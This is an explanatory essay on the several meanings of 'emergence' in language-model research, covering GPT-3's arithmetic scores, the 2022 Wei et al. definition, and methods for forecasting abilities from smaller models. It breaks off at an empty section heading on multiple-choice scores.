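# The several meanings of emergence in machine learning

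## Language models, scale, and four things called emergence

In machine learning, "emergence" usually means the appearance of new abilities in neural networks as developers make the networks larger or train them on more data. The word comes from the study of complex systems, where it describes systems whose behaviour is hard to work out from their parts, such as ant colonies, markets and brains. Journalists, researchers and members of the US Congress have all used it, and CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, finds that confusion about its meaning has often hampered their discussions. People call an ability emergent for any of four reasons, which can occur separately: nobody could have forecast it, its test score rises sharply, it rests on a new kind of organisation inside the network, or nobody trained the network to have it.

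### What a language model learns, and how people test it

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Tokens are words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed list. The network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called parameters. These start out random and are set by training, without anyone programming in grammar or multiplication tables. During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next in some text, then adjusts the parameters to make that token slightly more probable.

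The error that training reduces is the loss. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) · Σ log p(token t | all earlier tokens)

With natural logarithms, a correct token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. A loss of zero would mean that the model gave every correct token a probability of 1.

Scale means the size of a training run, measured in parameters, tokens of training data, or training compute, which is the number of floating-point operations (FLOP) the training takes. Loss falls regularly with scale. A scaling law is a formula fitted to that fall, often a power law such as L = a·C^(−b), where L is loss, C is training compute, and a and b are constants. Under this formula, every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same fraction. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) introduced OpenAI's GPT-3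 in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* and found that an earlier power law held for two more orders of magnitude of compute, with only small deviations.

People want language models to translate, summarize and do arithmetic, and rarely care about loss itself. These are called downstream tasks because they are used to test the model, whereas next-token prediction is used to train it. Scores on individual downstream tasks change less smoothly than loss, and the argument about emergence starts with this difference.

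Interpreting such scores requires understanding few-shot prompting, chance level and exact match. In few-shot prompting, the tester gives the model some worked examples followed by a new problem, and the model continues the text. The model's parameters do not change, so anything it learns from the examples is in-context learning rather than further training. A one-shot prompt has a single example, and a zero-shot prompt has only an instruction or a question. Chance level is the score expected from guessing. It is 20% on the five-option analogy questions that Brown and colleagues took from an American college entrance exam, and close to zero where the model has to produce a number of its own. Exact match gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model misses one carry when adding 556 and 497 and answers 1,043 instead of 1,053, it has three of the four digits right but scores the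 same as if it had answered with an unrelated word.

### Three horizontal axes

To call a change sudden is to say that something rises steeply along some axis, and writers on emergence use three different ones.

Researchers who study scale compare separately trained models. The GPT-3 family has eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and OpenAI trained each on 300 billion tokens. A steep rise in performance plotted against model size means that a large model does far better than a separately trained smaller one. It doesn't show how models would perform at sizes that nobody has trained.

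Other researchers follow one network through training and plot its loss or score against the number of training steps. A jump in this plot need not correspond to a jump as models get larger. An ability could appear abruptly in every training run, at every model size, while the final score rises gradually from small models to large ones. It could also develop gradually during each run, with final scores that jump sharply between one model size and the next.

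Newspaper readers follow language models by release date. Between releases, developers may change the size, the data, the training method and the recommended way of prompting, so a jump by date has many possible causes. One is a big step in size. GPT-3 had ten times as many parameters as any earlier non-sparse language model (one that uses all its parameters on every token), so even an ability that improves smoothly with scale would have jumped when OpenAI released the model. CSET describes forecasting competitions, run by Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt, that also concern progress by date. In 2021, participants dramatically underestimated how well language models would do on certain tasks by 2022. A year later, their forecasts for 2023 were much more accurate. A bad forecast of this kind may come from not knowing how abilities grow with scale, but it may equally come from not knowing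 what companies were about to build.

### Three-digit addition in the GPT-3 family

Writing on emergence often cites an arithmetic test by Brown and colleagues. They drew 2,000 pairs of whole numbers at random from 0 to 999 and asked each of their eight models for the sums, in questions such as "What is 556 plus 497?". In the few-shot condition, the model first saw 50 worked examples. The metric was exact match. The best blind guess, always answering 999, would be right once in a thousand problems.

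The appendix to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* lists the percentage of correct answers at every size:

| Parameters | Three-digit, zero-shot | Three-digit, one-shot | Three-digit, few-shot | Two-digit, few-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 2.0 |
| 350 million | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.45 | 4.1 |
| 760 million | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 3.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.55 | 4.5 |
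| 2.7 billion | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.75 | 8.9 |
| 6.7 billion | 0.25 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 11.9 |
| 13 billion | 1.40 | 15.4 | 8.4 | 55.5 |
| 175 billion | 34.2 | 65.5 | 80.4 | 100 |

Later authors mostly quote three rounded figures from the few-shot column: about 1% at 6 billion parameters (18 of 2,000 problems correct), 8% at 13 billion (168) and 80% at 175 billion (1,608). The smallest model got three of the 2,000 problems right.

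This is a clear case of emergence by the definition in the most-cited paper on the subject. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. Four further questions remain open, and each corresponds to something people mean by "emergence".

### Four questions about one curve

In the *unpredictability sense*, an ability is emergent if nobody could have forecast it from the results of smaller models. A straight line through the few-shot scores at 2.7 and 6.7 billion parameters, with size on a logarithmic scale, gives about 1.4% for the 175-billion model. The same kind of line through the scores at 6.7 and 13 billion gives 38%, and a power law through those two points gives an impossible score, far above 100%. A forecaster who also looked at the two-digit scores would have seen that the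 13-billion model already solved more than half of those easier sums, and might have predicted a high score for that reason alone. Whether the jump was unpredictable therefore depends on the forecasting method and the evidence allowed. Judging it would take a forecast written down before OpenAI tested the largest model, because the finished curve already includes the result to be forecast.

An ability is emergent in the *sharpness sense* if its score stays near chance and then rises steeply along some axis. The few-shot column appears to fit this definition, but how steep the rise looks depends a good deal on how the graph is drawn. With parameters on a logarithmic axis, the curve is steepest at the end, rising 26 points per tenfold increase between 6.7 and 13 billion parameters and 64 points per tenfold increase after that. On an ordinary axis, it is steeper before 13 billion, at 1.2 points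 per extra billion parameters, than after, at 0.4. The largest model is also more than thirteen times the size of the next largest, with no measurements in between, so the score could have jumped at 20 billion parameters or risen gradually all the way. The scores also depend on the prompt (the 13-billion model did better with one example than with fifty) and on the metric, since one that gives partial credit produces a smoother curve. The graph shows a large rise in exact-match accuracy somewhere between the sizes of the two largest models.

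A score also doesn't show how a model arrives at its answers. In the *new-mechanism sense*, which goes back to the physicist Philip Anderson, an ability is emergent if it rests on an internal organisation that calls for a new, simpler description at a higher level. For addition, that description might be "it adds column by column and carries", instead of a list of billions of parameter values. The 175-billion-parameter model gives different outputs from the 13-billion one, perhaps because it contains a procedure that the smaller model lacks, or perhaps because it runs the same procedure with fewer mistakes. Either explanation would fit the same scores.

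Brown and colleagues did look for evidence beyond the curve. The large model's wrong answers often came from failing to carry a 1, which they took as a sign that it was attempting the calculation rather than recalling a memorised table. This is reasonable evidence against pure memorisation but weak evidence that anything new appeared at 175 billion parameters, because it doesn't show what the smaller models were doing. Good scores can also mislead on this point. *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models* (2024) studied addition in the expectation that a model good at it would have learned general rules, but reports that Gemma-2-2b, a small Google model, had not. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, would reserve the word "emergence" for this sense, and they hold that outward behaviour alone can never establish it without examining the network's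 internals.

In the *untrained-for sense*, a behaviour is emergent if nobody explicitly trained the model to show it. Stanford HAI's *Examining Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2022), a piece for a general audience that shares two authors with the 2022 paper, cites GPT-3's success at multiplying two-digit numbers without explicit training for it, though the model got only 29.2% of those products right. The addition scores are labelled few-shot, which rules out any fine-tuning on sums, but the curve doesn't show what the training text contained.

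Brown and colleagues searched that text for their 2,000 addition problems in two written forms and found 17 of them, so the model can hardly have looked up its answers. It may still have had plenty of practice, because whenever a sum occurs in the training text, giving a higher probability to the correct digits lowers the loss, whether or not anyone at OpenAI was thinking about arithmetic. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey, reports that models' arithmetic scores are highly correlated with how often the inputs occur in text corpora. Whether that counts as training for addition depends on what "explicitly" means. The ability can be called emergent if explicit training requires that someone set out to teach addition, but probably not if it is enough that something in training rewarded it.

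### Equivocation

The four meanings of "emergence" cause trouble mainly when people equivocate, using the word in one meaning in a premise and in another in the conclusion. For example, suppose a beer is labelled "light" because it has few calories. In some countries "light beer" means beer with little alcohol, and a visitor from one of them says that a driver can safely have a light beer with lunch. Someone who concludes from this that the labelled beer is safe for drivers has equivocated on "light", even though the label was accurate and the visitor was right about the beer he had in mind. The mistake is easy to miss because low-calorie beers often do contain less alcohol.

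A steep rise in scores on three-digit addition does not show that nobody could have forecast the ability. The argument that it does relies on two meanings of "emergent". It calls the ability emergent because the score rises steeply, then concludes that the ability was unforeseeable because emergent abilities are the ones nobody can forecast. Specialists make the same move in passing. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey of the field by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), treats abrupt improvements on benchmarks as highlighting the "inherent unpredictability" of emergent behaviour. The conclusion about addition could still be true, but anyone who draws it has to show separately that steep rises cannot be forecast.

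## How one 2022 definition joined the four meanings

Specialists move easily from "steep" to "unforeseeable" partly because the paper most of them cite, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., June 2022), does the same. Researchers had been applying the word "emergence" to large neural networks since at least summer 2021, and not all in the same sense.

### The word before the definition

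In August 2021 a large group at Stanford coined the term "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that people can then adapt to many tasks. In *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) summed up the importance of these models in two words, "homogenization" (more and more applications rely on the same few methods) and "emergence". By emergence they meant that a system's behaviour is "implicitly induced rather than explicitly constructed", and they saw it growing over thirty years of AI research. With machine learning, the way to solve a task emerges from examples. With deep learning, the features that represent the input also emerge, and with foundation models, so do whole functions such as in-context learning. This definition doesn't require a model to be large or its behaviour to appear suddenly. Even a spam filter fitted by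 simple statistical regression has emergent behaviour in this sense, because nobody wrote its rules.

Their best-known example does involve size. GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters compared with 1.5 billion for its predecessor GPT-2, permits in-context learning, which they call "an emergent property that was neither specifically trained for nor anticipated to arise". This description covers both how OpenAI trained GPT-3 and what people expected. Even if nobody anticipated in-context learning, that doesn't make it emergent in the unpredictability sense, since perhaps nobody had tried to forecast it from smaller models.

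A month later Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, described "spontaneously emergent capabilities" and models whose designers do not at first realise what the models can do. Their examples have less in common than the label suggests. GPT-3 models gained arithmetic as they became larger, without being explicitly trained in it. A different network's test score climbed from chance to perfect as it trained for longer, with no increase in size, while its training loss stayed level. And users of an image generator discovered after its release that adding "generated by Unreal Engine" (a video-game engine) to a request gave much better pictures. In this last case neither the model nor its training had grown. Users had found a better way of asking, which is an example of what researchers call elicitation, the use of prompts, tools or fine-tuning to bring out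 what a model can already do.

Jacob Steinhardt, who co-wrote that paper, defined emergence in a January 2022 blog post, quoted by CSET, as "qualitative changes that arise from quantitative increases in scale". He reserved "phase transition" for sharp changes. Uranium starts a nuclear reaction abruptly once it is packed densely enough, whereas people took up specialised trades more gradually as communities grew. Steinhardt's usage counts both as emergence but only the first as a phase transition, so it separates sharpness from the other meanings of emergence.

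### The definition and the table

Three of the sixteen people who wrote *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* had also worked on the Stanford report. The paper opens with a general definition adapted from Steinhardt: "Emergence is when quantitative changes in a system result in qualitative changes in behavior." Wei and colleagues acknowledge that emergence has many reasonable interpretations, but for language models they adopt a narrower definition, which counts an ability as emergent when larger models have it and it is "not present in smaller models".

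"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" uses published results, without training new models, to plot test scores against training compute, with one point for each separately trained model. The curves for few-shot tasks cover five model families: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. A task counts as emergent if scores stay at chance up to some scale and then rise well above it. The paper measures scale mainly by compute and secondarily by parameter count, but neither captures it completely. For example, Chinchilla has a quarter of Gopher's parameters but took about as much compute to train. The paper doesn't plot scores against the amount of training data because many families use the same amount at every model size.

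"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" also applies the word "emergent" to techniques. A way of prompting or fine-tuning counts as emergent if it has no effect on performance, or harms it, until the model is large enough. Examples are chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out intermediate steps before its answer, and the "scratchpad", for which developers fine-tune a model to produce intermediate results.

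The main table of the paper gives the scale at which each ability or technique first shows up. Some of its entries, in order of compute:

| Ability or technique | Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratchpad for eight-digit addition | 8.9 × 10^19 | 40 million | LaMDA |
| Three-digit addition and subtraction | 2.3 × 10^22 | 13 billion | GPT-3 |
| Chain-of-thought prompting on maths word problems | 1.3 × 10^23 | 68 billion | LaMDA |
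| Four- and five-digit addition and subtraction | 3.1 × 10^23 | 175 billion | GPT-3 |
| TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answering | 5.0 × 10^23 | 280 billion | Gopher |
| Word in Context, a test of word meaning | 2.5 × 10^24 | 540 billion | PaLM |

The last entry in the table took about 28,000 times as much compute as the first, so the table does not support the idea of a single critical size at which language models change character. "Present" in the table means only clearly better than guessing. Three-digit arithmetic is listed as present at 13 billion parameters, but GPT-3 at that size, given fifty worked examples, still got more than nine in ten additions wrong. A reader who takes "present" to mean "able to do the task" will place addition one model too early.

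### How the wording moves

In the paper's abstract, the definition is followed by the claim that emergent abilities "cannot be predicted simply by extrapolating the performance of smaller models". The sentence begins with "Thus", which presents unpredictability as a consequence of absence in small models, but a claim about forecasting needs its own evidence. The word "simply" limits the claim to one method, extending the line of earlier scores. The broader claim in the introduction, that some tasks "cannot be predicted ahead of time", has no such limit.

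The Word in Context test is the paper's best example of the unpredictability sense. GPT-3 did no better than chance on it with one example, even at 175 billion parameters. Brown and colleagues suspected that the network's design or training objective was the cause, and suggested trying a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google then trained PaLM, which like GPT-3 reads in only one direction, and its score rose well above chance between the 62-billion and 540-billion-parameter versions. This is good evidence that a flat curve can mislead informed people, though it doesn't show that every forecasting method would have failed.

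Wei and colleagues introduce sharpness when they describe their graphs, in which performance is near-random "until a certain critical threshold of scale is reached" and then increases substantially. Their definition doesn't require this. An ability that rose gradually from zero to 90% over ten model sizes would be absent in the smallest model and present in the largest, so it would meet the definition. CSET gives the example of professional basketball players, who have abilities that they lacked at the age of five and gained through steady improvement. In practice, though, Wei and colleagues use a stricter definition than the one they printed. When they discuss GPT-3's record score on TriviaQA, a question-answering test, and similar records by other models, they say that these abilities are "not necessarily emergent since they have smooth, predictable scaling curves".

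"Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" calls the change a "phase transition", which it defines as a dramatic change that "would not have been foreseen by examining smaller-scale systems". Steinhardt had used the phrase for sharpness alone. The 2022 definition adds unpredictability, so anyone who calls a steep curve a phase transition in this sense is also calling it unforeseeable.

Wei and colleagues bring in the new-mechanism sense by tracing their general definition to Philip Anderson's 1972 essay "More Is Different", which is about the new concepts and laws that scientists need at each new level of complexity. The citation gives the word scientific standing, but the paper's evidence comes from test results, and it does not examine the networks' internal workings.

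The untrained-for sense comes last, in the discussion. The authors argue that few-shot tasks are "also unpredictable" in the sense that they are "not explicitly included in pre-training" (the initial training on next-token prediction). But the paper's own example of TriviaQA shows that developers can leave a task out of training and still forecast the result. GPT-3 answered those questions from a few-shot prompt, without fine-tuning on the test, and its scores followed a smooth and predictable curve.

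None of this makes the survey of results wrong, and more than one meaning may well hold at once for several of its tasks. Journalists have at times stretched the word further. CSET cites a voiceover on the American television programme *60 Minutes* that said some AI systems "are teaching themselves skills that they weren't expected to have". No scientific definition of emergence has included the claim that models teach themselves.

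### The authors' own cautions

The paper contains several warnings that later users of its definition tend to leave out, including one about metrics. Wei and colleagues note that scoring long answers by exact match "may disguise compounding incremental improvements as emergence". They checked this on six tasks from BIG-Bench, a crowd-sourced collection of more than 200 tests. Small models scored near chance on the usual metrics for these tasks, but their loss on the correct answers was already improving with size.

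The small models lack the ability when scored by exact match but already show some progress towards it when measured by loss, so "not present" in the definition means nothing until someone names the metric. The authors did not think that metrics explained everything. They pointed out that sharp rises also occur on classification tasks, where the model only has to pick the right label, and that they could not predict from the falling loss at what scale the ordinary scores would rise sharply.

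On 14 BIG-Bench tasks, LaMDA with 137 billion parameters and GPT-3 with 175 billion performed near chance, while the 62-billion-parameter PaLM did better than chance, with less training compute than either. Likely reasons include PaLM's better training data, which had more code and more languages than LaMDA's, and design differences such as splitting numbers into digits. Nobody has tested each difference separately, because training that many models would cost too much. These results contradict a literal reading of the definition, because a smaller model has the ability and larger ones lack it. The definition works only within one family of models, where the developers change the scale and keep nearly everything else fixed.

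Some thresholds in the table were already out of date when the paper appeared. The entry for instruction-following is a LaMDA-based model with 68 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on written instructions had made models with 8 billion parameters or fewer worse at new tasks. Another group soon got similar behaviour from an 11-billion-parameter model with a different architecture, and OpenAI used fine-tuning and human feedback to produce a 1.3-billion-parameter model whose outputs human raters preferred to those of much larger models. The table therefore records the scale at which researchers first saw each ability, given the data and methods of the time. "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" acknowledges that this scale is not a fixed property of the ability.

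### Rival lists of meanings

Other researchers have since tried to sort out what people mean by the word. The most detailed attempt is by Rogers and Luccioni (2024), in *Position*, who found at least four uses in research on language models. CSET separates two meanings, and Krakauer and colleagues three kinds of claim. Their categories match the four senses only in part:

| Who | Category | Sense it corresponds to |
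|---|---|---|
| Rogers and Luccioni | The model shows it without explicit training for it | Untrained-for |
| | The model learned it from the pre-training data | None |
| | Smaller models lack it and larger ones have it | None by itself |
| | It appears sharply and at unforeseeable scales | Sharpness and unpredictability together |
| CSET | The whole is hard to work out from its parts | Close to new-mechanism |
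| | It appears suddenly and unpredictably with scale | Sharpness and unpredictability together |
| Krakauer and colleagues | Accuracy jumps as the model or its data grows | Sharpness, often with surprise |
| | Nobody specifically trained the model for it | Untrained-for |
| | The network builds an internal "world model" | New-mechanism |

The entry about pre-training data matches none of the four senses, and Rogers and Luccioni call it the opposite of the untrained-for meaning. They cite a 2023 paper by Deshpande and colleagues that treats emergence as evidence of "the advantages of pre-training". One researcher can call an ability emergent because the model learned it from its data, and another because nobody trained the model to have it. Both can be right about the same ability if "trained" refers to what developers intended. For example, a model might learn arithmetic from sums that happen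 to occur in web text. Rogers and Luccioni would call such abilities "learned properties". They also split the untrained-for meaning in two, according to whether the training data contained nothing relevant or the developers did not know that it did. Much of their argument about training data depends on this distinction.

They also criticise the 2022 definition, which they argue is questionable if researchers can get the same behaviour out of smaller models. And if both large and small models have seen material close to the test, the larger ones should do better anyway because they have more capacity to learn it. An ability could then meet the definition just because larger models memorise the material more easily.

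The three lists differ more on the complex-systems meaning than they appear to. CSET calls an ability emergent when it is hard to see how it arises from millions or billions of parameters, which is true of every ability of a neural network. Rogers and Luccioni describe a similarly broad meaning, using the example of a tornado, which behaves differently from the dust and debris in it. They accept that language models are emergent in this sense, since nobody can yet explain from the weights what information the models encode, but a small network that sorts film reviews into positive and negative would be emergent too. Krakauer and colleagues require nearly the opposite, that a simpler description of the system works. A network too tangled to describe simply at any level would meet CSET's standard but not theirs. The new-mechanism sense follows Krakauer and colleagues, because a meaning that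 covers every trained network cannot distinguish one ability from another.

Most of the literature instead uses the sharpness sense, which the 2022 paper added to its definition when it described the curves. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, covers around 100 papers. By Krakauer and colleagues' count, most of these papers equate emergence with abilities that appear discontinuously as data or models grow.

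### The definition in later papers

The merged meaning has also spread beyond research on text. *Computer Audition* (2024), a paper on machine learning for sound, describes emergence as the "'sudden' appearance of new capabilities (that the model was not explicitly trained for)" as a result of scale. It puts the lack of explicit training in brackets, as if that were a detail of the sudden appearance.

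The 2022 account was still in use in 2026. Steele and Katz (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Multi-Hop Contextual Reasoning in Mid-Scale Language Models*, credit Wei and colleagues with finding tasks on which performance "remains at chance level until a threshold model size, then rapidly improves". They repeat the description of the curves but not the definition, and they mention the objection that such thresholds may come from the choice of metric. One paper can't show how common the usage remains, but this one does show what the description leads people to look for. Steele and Katz tested four models on puzzles that require combining facts from different parts of a text, and fitted an S-shaped curve to the results. The curve put the threshold at about 50 billion parameters, an estimate they call highly speculative. None of their own models used more than 13 billion parameters at a time, and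 the fit relied heavily on a single result for a 70-billion-parameter model, taken from earlier literature.

Their measurements also show the difficulty that appeared with PaLM four years earlier. When each model worked alone, Meta's 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3 solved five of 15 puzzles, and the older 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 solved one.

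## Emergence as unpredictability from smaller models

Because predictability depends on the forecaster's method and evidence, the unpredictability sense needs more detail than "nobody could have forecast it".

### What the claim has to specify

Suppose a developer trains a model at scale S and tests it, and a forecaster uses a given method to predict its score from the results of models of scale S/k or smaller, where k is the gap in scale. For that method and gap, the score is unpredictable to within an error e if the forecast misses it by more than e. Evidence can't confirm or refute a claim of unpredictability that leaves out the method, the gap or the error.

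A straight line through GPT-3's addition scores at 6.7 and 13 billion parameters missed the score of the largest model, which has 175 billion, by 42 points. With that method and a roughly 13-fold gap in parameters, the score is unpredictable to within 10 points but predictable to within 50, a margin too wide to be useful. If OpenAI had also trained a model with 170 billion parameters, almost any method would have come close.

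Even loss, the standard example of a predictable quantity, can look unpredictable when the small models are tuned too little. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, fitted scaling laws to models of 4 to 34 million parameters. They kept the model sizes the same and varied only how many combinations of hyperparameters they tried at each size. Hyperparameters are settings, such as the learning rate, that developers choose before training. With four combinations per size they saw no law, and with 16 they still could not estimate one reliably. With 256 they got an accurate law, which they checked on models of up to 268 million parameters.

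### Four claims under one word

Someone who calls an ability unpredictable may be making any of these claims:

| Claim | What it would take to show it |
|---|---|
| A straight line through the smaller models' scores misses the result | One failed extrapolation |
| Every known method misses it | A trial of every known method, repeated whenever a new one appears |
| No method could get it right | A proof that the smaller models' results lack the necessary information |
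| Nobody tried to forecast it | A look at what people did beforehand |

The flat curves that Wei and colleagues collected help show how well a straight line fitted to smaller models' results predicts the performance of larger ones. The Stanford report's remark that nobody anticipated in-context learning is evidence only of what people expected.

Showing that prediction is impossible is much harder. Some philosophers define "strong emergence" so that nobody could work out the whole from its parts even in principle, but CSET notes that such definitions "certainly do not apply to deep learning". A trained model's scores follow from its code, its data and the random numbers it starts with, and a developer can always find out the scores by training the model. A narrower claim, that the results of small models don't contain enough information to determine a large model's score, might still be true.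 A list of failed methods would not prove it, since the next method might succeed.

### From "absent" to "unpredictable"

The 2022 paper concludes that if smaller models lack an ability, its appearance in larger models can't be predicted from them. This follows almost automatically if the only method allowed is extrapolating the smaller models' scores. When those scores are all at chance, the extrapolation stays at chance and misses any later rise. The conclusion doesn't follow for other methods, as an artificial test can show.

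Suppose a model passes a test if its loss on a fixed set of texts is below 2, and that this loss follows the scaling law L = 4 · (C/10^18)^(−0.05), where C is training compute in FLOP. A developer trains three models, with 10^18, 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP, and measures losses of 4.0, 3.2 and 2.5. All three fail. But the law fitted to these losses reaches 2 at about 10^24 FLOP, so the developer can predict that a model trained with 10^23 FLOP will fail and one trained with 10^25 will pass. Passing is emergent by the 2022 definition, because it is absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, but the developer predicted it from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute.

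The forecast works because the developer can measure the small models' loss and knows how the score depends on it. For real tests, that dependence is usually unknown, as it was for the six BIG-Bench tasks on which Wei and colleagues measured loss. Their conclusion that the ability could not be predicted from smaller models may well have been right for those tasks, given the methods they had, but it does not follow solely from the ability's absence in those models.

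An ability doesn't have to be absent in small models to be unpredictable from them. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives the example of Hindsight Neglect, a test of whether a model can judge a bet by its odds instead of by how it turned out. Scores had been falling as models grew, which suggested that a larger model would do even worse, but GPT-4 reversed the trend.

### Forecasts from small models that sometimes succeed

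The GPT-4 report also contains the best-known successful forecast. Shortly after the training run began, OpenAI accurately predicted GPT-4's final loss on a collection of its internal code. It fitted the formula L = a·C^b + c, where C is training compute and c is the loss that would remain however much compute was used, to runs that had used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

OpenAI then did the same for a downstream task, the HumanEval set of programming problems, where a model passes if it writes a working Python function. From runs with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, it fitted the relationship

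−(average of log pass rate) = α · C^(−β)

where α and β are positive constants. It registered its predictions before training ended, using only information from before training began. It sorted all but the 15 hardest problems into six groups, according to how smaller models had done on them. The report has a graph for the third-easiest group, where the forecast was very accurate. On the other groups the forecasts did almost as well, except that GPT-4 fell short of the prediction on the easiest problems.

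OpenAI chose its target in advance, as a good forecaster should, because this prevents anyone from dropping the failures later. But success on one chosen target is weak evidence that the method works on others, and the report does not list every test that OpenAI tried to forecast. The choice of problems also favoured the method. Very low pass rates are hard to estimate, so OpenAI used only problems that every model in the fit had solved at least once in many attempts. This excludes abilities that small models appear to lack entirely, which are the ones people usually call emergent. Outsiders can't extend the method to these abilities because, as *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* points out, OpenAI has not disclosed it.

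*Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* (2023) questioned whether small models lack these abilities at all. A model that solves a problem once in 50,000 attempts will almost certainly score zero on an ordinary test. The paper's procedure, PassUntil, lets the model keep trying until it has succeeded a set number of times, usually once or twice, then divides successes by attempts to estimate its success rate. Hu, Liu and colleagues stopped at about 100,000 attempts, enough to detect success rates of around one in 100,000.

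They trained two series of models, with 30 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and used those of up to 1.5 billion to predict the largest. Their formula was success rate = exp(−c·N^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters. They fitted it once to the average over each test, and once to every problem separately, with some help from the loss on problems that were too hard for the small models. Their published figures give these errors, as percentages of the true rate:

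| Test (model series) | True success rate | Error with one curve per test | Error with one curve per problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (1) | 5.99% | +9.3% | −0.05% |
| HumanEval (2) | 4.28% | +21.3% | +2.9% |
| Date Understanding (2) | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Emoji Movie (2) | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19.3% |

The abstract reports only the smallest of the eight errors, 0.05%. Emoji Movie, in which the model names a film from a row of emoji, is the one test here that other researchers had cited as an example of emergence. The more elaborate method's prediction of the success rate on that test was off by almost a fifth. The gap in scale was also small. The target model had 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest model and, because training data grew in proportion, used about 2.6 times the compute.

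PassUntil does establish that models can improve steadily while still scoring zero on an ordinary test. It doesn't work for multiple-choice questions, because a model can soon pass by guessing. Hu and colleagues also tried eight BIG-Bench tasks in which the model has to pick up an unusual pattern from examples. On five of them, success rates rose faster than the formula allows. They found another formula that fitted after seeing the results, but they write that predicting performance on such tasks is still a long way off. On the other three, some of the smallest models never succeeded in 100,000 attempts.

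*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) tested how large the gap in compute can be before forecasts of this kind fail. It forecast the success rate of the 12-billion-parameter version of Pythia, a family of openly available models, using only models below a compute limit that was varied. Forecasts were useful when the limit was within about a factor of 100 of the target's compute. At lower limits, the errors grew and the fitted constants became unreliable. The result covers only one model family and one benchmark, but it gives a rough idea of k for an openly described method.

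### Forecasts when every small model is guessing

In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) took on the harder problem of predicting when larger models will begin to do better than chance if every available model scores at chance from a few-shot prompt. They called OpenAI's thousandfold forecast a prediction of "post-emergence" abilities, and knew of no existing method for making predictions before emergence.

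Their method uses fine-tuning, in this case further training on examples of the task. A fine-tuned model begins to beat chance at a lower scale than one that only sees a prompt, and the more examples it gets, the lower that threshold is. Snell and colleagues therefore fine-tuned small models on different numbers of examples, found the threshold for each, and fitted the curve

E(D) = a · (log D)^b + c

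where D is the number of examples and E is the pre-training loss at which the ability appears. They then followed the curve back to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

They tested this on OpenLLaMA, another open model family. They fitted the curve to copies of the 3-billion-parameter model saved at different points in its training, then checked the prediction against the 7- and 13-billion-parameter models. The predicted loss threshold was within 0.1 of the true one on all four benchmarks. They then removed the better-trained copies to see how early the forecast would still work. On MMLU (exam questions in 57 subjects), it worked using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to succeed. The corresponding factors were 3.9 on GSM8K (school maths problems), 2.3 on CoLA (a grammar test) and 1.9 on CommonsenseQA.

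So prediction from models that are all near chance is possible, but over distances hundreds of times shorter than OpenAI's. The method also predicts only where improvement starts, not how good the model will become. Snell and colleagues picked four benchmarks on which they knew that larger models succeed, so the tests can't show how often the method would predict an ability that never arrives. They also made one forecast without knowing the answer, for a hard programming benchmark called APPS. The three LLaMA 2 models solve almost none of its problems, and the method put the threshold for that family at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They could not check the forecast because the largest LLaMA 2 model has 70 billion parameters.

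Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, measured models by their benchmark scores instead of their size. They gathered the scores of 77 public models from 21 families on standard benchmarks and found that three composite scores captured about 97% of the variation. They then fitted an S-shaped curve from these composites to the score on a new task, using 47 models trained with no more compute than the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, and tested it on 30 models trained with more. On four tasks from the 2022 list of emergent abilities, including three-digit subtraction and questions in Persian, this method predicted the stronger models' scores well, and far better than training compute did. They published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and reported that September that the formulas also held for 20 newer models,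 including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

This is good evidence against the claim that no known method can predict such abilities. It is weaker evidence that they can be predicted from smaller models alone. Some of the models in the fit already scored slightly above chance, and on the arithmetic tasks so many of the weaker models were nearly perfect that Ruan and colleagues had to lower the compute limit to make the exercise worthwhile. More importantly, a new model's place on the curve depends on its own scores on other benchmarks, so someone has to train it first. Forecasting before training would also require extrapolating the composites from compute. Within a single family the composites rise regularly with compute, but extrapolating them adds another possible source of error.

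In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, Kearns (2025) finds that the main composite is largely a stand-in for model size, and that composites built this way fit the chosen benchmarks too closely. His model, which separates size from ability and allows for measurement error, more accurately predicted benchmarks left out of the fit.

### Why multiple-choice scores resist prediction

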